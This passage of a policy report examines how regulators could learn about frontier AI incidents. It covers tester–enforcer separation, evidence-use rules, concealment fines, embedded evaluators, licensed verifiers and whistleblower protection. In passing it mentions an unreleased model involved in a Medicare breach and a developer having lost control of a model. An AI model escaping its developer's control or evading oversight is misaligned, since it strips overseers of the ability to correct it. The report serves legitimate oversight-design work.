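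In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, proposed in July 2026 a regulator that could compel developers to give it access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, doubted in February that redesigning AISI would improve its access, but Parliament could create such a regulator without changing AISI. Developers could then confide in AISI and answer to the new regulator, much as banks confide in the NCSC about security and answer to a separate financial regulator.

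### Keeping testers apart from enforcers

NASA's success in collecting aviation reports is good evidence for separating testers from enforcers, but the July FRONTIER bill does little to separate the two roles. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), one under secretary would make the rules, receive the incident reports and license the private verifiers. The commerce secretary would have to consult this official before suspending a model. The Justice Department would bring most federal lawsuits, but the under secretary could share developers' reports with it.

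OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would separate testing from release decisions more cleanly, by requiring CAISI to evaluate models but giving it no power to block their release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that these evaluations rely on methods that don't exist yet. Until those methods exist, officials will depend on developers to tell them about many dangers, which makes the separation more valuable.

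The objection to separating testers from enforcers is that a tester might learn of a serious danger and be unable to act on it. Companies may also welcome the separation mainly because it leaves enforcers weak and ill informed. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now.

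A law could list the few findings that a tester must pass on, as NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents. Under the July bill, for example, a private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Developers could then discuss everything else more freely. But they would be most guarded about the findings on the list, which are the worst ones, so the government would still need its own way to discover them.

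### Limiting how officials use a disclosure

A rule against using a developer's report as evidence could protect the developer a lot or very little. Under a narrow rule, officials could not show the report to a court, but they could read it, demand the computer records it described and use those instead. Under a broad rule, they also could not use any evidence the report led them to. American criminal law follows the broad rule when the government forces witnesses to testify about their own crimes.

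The choice matters more for AI than for aviation. Radar recordings and witnesses can often prove a pilot's mistake without the pilot's report, but nearly all the evidence of an incident during training is on the developer's own computers. The broad rule would therefore come close to full immunity. Nobody in Australia had noticed the Medicare breach before OpenAI's email, so under the broad rule the government there could probably never have penalized the company for it. The narrow rule would be fairer to victims, but it would reassure developers less, because their records would usually prove whatever they had admitted in the report.

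Legal protection that encourages candor can also shield negligence. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal, similarly argues that existing protections written for traditional military equipment can shield AI companies that supply the armed forces from liability, even for risks they should have anticipated.

One compromise would apply the broad rule to near misses and ambiguous test results, which have no victims to compensate, and the narrow rule to incidents that hurt someone. Developers would then want to classify harmful incidents as near misses. Google and OpenAI have already shown how much it matters who classifies an event, so an official would have to do it.

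Confidential reports can also hide risks from the public. Under the July bill, Congress and the president would get a yearly summary of incidents that left out companies' names. People who used a model might never find out that its developer had once lost control of it. The largest developers would have to publish their verifiers' reports within 30 days, but they could remove trade secrets and security information if they explained why.

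### A general duty of openness

A general duty like the one on British financial firms could cover the early hints that no list of incidents is likely to include.

The July FRONTIER Act includes only a limited duty of candor. A developer may not knowingly "convey a false impression" in the report it publishes about a new model. This could make companies more careful with reassuring statements like the one in Anthropic's August risk report. But the ban doesn't cover incident reports, and developers have no duty to volunteer information that nobody has listed for disclosure.

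The formula at the start of this report shows roughly what a general duty could add. In its example, the tester learned of 50% of serious findings, and developers volunteered only 10% of those that the duty in that example didn't cover. If a general duty raised that 10% to 40%, the tester would learn of 65% of serious findings.

A developer that has to guess what officials expect may report every odd result, and a small agency would struggle to read them all. American courts can also refuse to enforce penalties under a law that is too vague to follow.

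Officials could reduce these problems by responding to a developer's first omission with a warning and an explanation of what they had expected it to disclose. This would fit Ayres and Braithwaite's step-by-step approach. But the first omission might be the one that matters most.

### Heavier penalties for concealment

A fine that grows each day a developer conceals an incident can make reporting worthwhile even when discovery is fairly unlikely. In the earlier example, disclosing an incident would cost a developer $100 million. Suppose that if officials discover the incident at all, they do so after a year. Under the July bill, the fine for concealment could by then have reached $365 million, so the developer does better to report the incident at once if the chance of discovery is at least 22%. Under SB 53, that threshold is 99%.

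A daily fine also discourages companies that have already kept quiet from coming forward. After 200 days, a developer that discloses could owe $200 million for the delay, on top of the $100 million that disclosure costs it. It would then be better off disclosing only if the chance of discovery by the end of the year was at least 65%. Kaplow and Shavell's theory suggests solving this by cutting the accumulated fine for any company that reports before officials start asking.

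The penalty for concealing a failure should also be larger than the penalty for the failure itself, but the July bill doesn't ensure this. A developer could face the same daily fine for failing to report an incident as for breaking its own safety framework. If the incident happened because the company had ignored its framework, an honest report would expose that violation and lead to a fine now. By hiding the incident, the company would risk a second fine but might never have to pay either.

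Penalties for concealment can also encourage developers to avoid learning about problems. The 72 hours begin only when a developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can avoid reporting incidents in its old test runs by never reviewing them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* partly addresses this by proposing that defense contractors be liable for recklessly disregarding warning signs, as well as for knowingly concealing serious risks.

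Harsh fines for any omission would lead honest but nervous companies to report too much. Congress could avoid most of this overreporting by reserving the heaviest fines for deliberate or reckless concealment of a few kinds of serious event. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the company's managers knew, which is harder than proving that the company didn't file a report.

### Government evaluators inside companies

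If officials worked inside the companies, they would depend less on what developers chose to tell them. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. This would help with incidents like the Medicare breach, which involved an unreleased model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give federal examiners full access to facilities and models, modeled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, but would restrict the examiners to national security. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also called for independent monitors inside AI companies.

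Evaluators could read only a small part of a developer's records. If they checked a random 5% of training runs, they would have a 5% chance of catching an incident that happened in a single run, and a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 incidents that each happened in a different run. Random checks are therefore much better at revealing a recurring problem than a rare accident. Even one discovery would let evaluators ask about similar runs, which would make concealment riskier.

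Evaluators might also miss what a company withheld or grow too deferential to it, as some bank examiners did. The government could rotate evaluators between companies to keep them independent, but each new one would need time to learn how the developer's systems worked.

They would also be expensive. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up from a current appropriation of $15 million, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. It would also have let CAISI pay key technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, so if Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, the evaluators might not start work until the autumn of 2028.

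### Outside auditors

Private auditors could start sooner, and the companies in the White House accord have already agreed to hire some. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

The July FRONTIER bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could demand unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it would send the government and the developer a report at the same time, which would have to describe any material limits on what the verifier could see. This would be a big improvement on METR's visit to OpenAI, where the company set the limits.

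But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, which would give a verifier that wanted to keep its client a reason to be lenient. The under secretary would have to write rules against such conflicts of interest. However, a verifier could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. It would therefore also have good reason to list every weakness it could think of, and officials might have trouble telling which ones were serious.

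A verifier could also refer violations to prosecutors. Employees might then be more guarded with the verifier, so the government would get a less candid account. Access to the original records would reduce this problem, because the verifier could check much of what employees told it.

### Protecting employees who report problems

Engineers often know about a near miss long before auditors do. The June draft protected whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the July bill does not. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

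An employee could at least report an incident through the confidential channel that the July bill opens to the public. But the bill would not stop the company from firing that employee. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review reports from the public, so officials could lawfully ignore an engineer who contradicted the company's account.

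Protecting employees who report problems makes it more likely that events confined to a company's computers will be discovered, and costs the government very little. Protection might also lead a company to tell fewer of its own staff about problems, in case one of them reported it. That would be a loss, as Goldman Sachs's failure to inform its British regulator showed. A law could reduce this fear by protecting confidential reports to a government body but not leaks to newspapers. The public would then depend on officials to act, and some employees would trust a newspaper more.

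An employee's report can be useful even if it is incomplete. If officials can demand information, as the EU's AI Office can, an engineer only has to tell them which training run to ask about.
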